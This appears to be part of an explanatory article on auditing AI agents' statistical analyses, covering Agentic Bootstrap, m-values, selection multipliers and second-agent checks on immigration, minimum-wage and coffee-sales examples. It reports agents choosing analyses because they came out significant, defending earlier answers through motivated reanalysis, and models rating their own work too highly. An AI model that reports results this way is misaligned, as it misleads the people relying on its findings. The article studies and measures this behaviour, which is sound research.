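Finding hundreds of defensible analyses used to take dozens of research teams. Miao and colleagues use agents to generate them, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, the set is the 4,392 specifications mentioned earlier, which came from the agents with opposing beliefs and 20 more with no stated belief. The set cost about \$100 to produce, and anyone can use it to judge any result on the same question and data.

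The choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling error did. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A reader who sees only one analysis and its interval will therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 results that 42 human teams had reported. Of these results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' own significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

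A less damning explanation is that the methods differed. The m-values come from Z statistics, which depend on the standard error as well as the estimate. An agent had checked and repaired the standard errors in the reference set, but nobody had done this for the human results. A team that ignored the similarity between people from the same country would get too small a standard error and an extreme Z statistic without selecting anything. About a fifth of the human results also came from types of model that the agents never used. We therefore can't tell from the 13.5% figure why the human results differ from the agents'.

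### Does the m-value measure the right thing?

Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which analyses the agents happen to propose. In the coffee example, suppose the reviewer adds 100 analyses by agents with a strong belief in discounts, and 15 of them give a rise of 3.8% or more. Now 21 of the 300 analyses give a rise at least that large, and the m-value goes from 0.06 to 0.14, even though the sales data and the agent's analysis haven't changed.

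Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated set of analyses. As evidence that their set is not arbitrary, they rebuilt it with Codex running on GPT-5.4. The human results ranked nearly the same (correlation 0.93), and 93% of them stayed on the same side of 0.05. This is reassuring about the choice of model, but it doesn't test the choice of beliefs or the instructions, which told agents to vary seven listed kinds of choice. The football chart suggests that a list made in advance will miss some decisions that many analysts face.

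The method also relies on assigning agents opposing beliefs so that they try a wide range of analyses. Assigned beliefs have little effect on newer models, so their agents may try a narrower range, which would make ordinary results look extreme.

A deeper problem is that a typical analysis can be wrong. Suppose that some tills counted sales twice, and only three of the 200 coffee analyses fixed this. If those three gave the lowest estimates, the correct results would look unusual, with m-values of at most 0.03, because the other 197 analyses shared the same error. The m-value is useful for deciding which results need an explanation, but it shouldn't be used to decide which analysis is right. In this case, the repair to the till data would be a very good explanation for the low estimates.

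### The two measures on one result

Gunsilius and colleagues calculated both measures for Luna's immigration finding, using 811 analyses from 60 new runs to find the m-value.

| | Selection multiplier | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The agent and its prompt | The data |
| What changes | The data | The analysis |
| Question it answers | Did the choice follow the result? | Is the result unusual among defensible analyses? |
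| Luna's immigration finding | 2.42 | 0.23 |

The measures are compatible. Luna was more than twice as likely to choose this analysis when it came out significant, but many other defensible analyses of the same surveys gave results at least as strong. An agent can also get an unusual result without selecting it. If the coffee agent had planned to compare shops within a region before seeing any sales, its multiplier would be about 1, even if few other analyses gave 3.8%.

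For a recheck, the multiplier comes closer to measuring motivated reanalysis, because it reflects how the agent's choice depends on the result. But it treats a small p-value as the favourable result, and an agent won't always be defending one. An agent defending a first report of no effect would prefer analyses with large p-values. Its multiplier could then fall below 1, and the correction would make its p-value smaller. The coffee agent first reported a rise, so a significant fall would be unwelcome despite its small p-value. To detect the defence of a particular answer, a researcher would have to sort the subsamples by whether they support it.

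The m-value takes less work and is easier for the manager to use. If the defensible analyses of the coffee data range from a fall of 1% to a rise of 4%, the manager can see, without knowing how the agent behaved, that "confirmed" was too strong.

### A fresh agent

The simplest check is to ask a second agent to do the analysis from scratch, without showing it the first answer or telling it the result the manager wants. This also avoids the inflated ratings that models tend to give their own recent work.

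If the second agent disagrees with the first and finds a rise of 0.5%, the manager can have someone change one choice at a time in the first script until it matches the second. This would show whether the difference comes from a bug, the holiday weeks or the comparison group. Whatever the cause, the manager should keep both results on record.

Agreement is harder to interpret when both agents run on the same model. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the think tank's request to 20 fresh copies of Luna with the full immigration data. Thirteen led with the same analysis as the original, as did 11 of 20 copies working for a team that wanted less immigration. Their agreement is mainly evidence that Luna tends to choose this analysis, not that the effect is real.

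A different model is therefore a better choice for the second agent. Miao and colleagues had an OpenAI model review their Claude agents' analyses for a similar reason. The model's maker may matter too. On the minimum-wage data, three OpenAI models had multipliers between 1.7 and 2.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5's was about 1, despite its many false findings in the employment trials. Any two models may still both expect price cuts to raise sales, so it also helps to hide the names of the product and the treatment.
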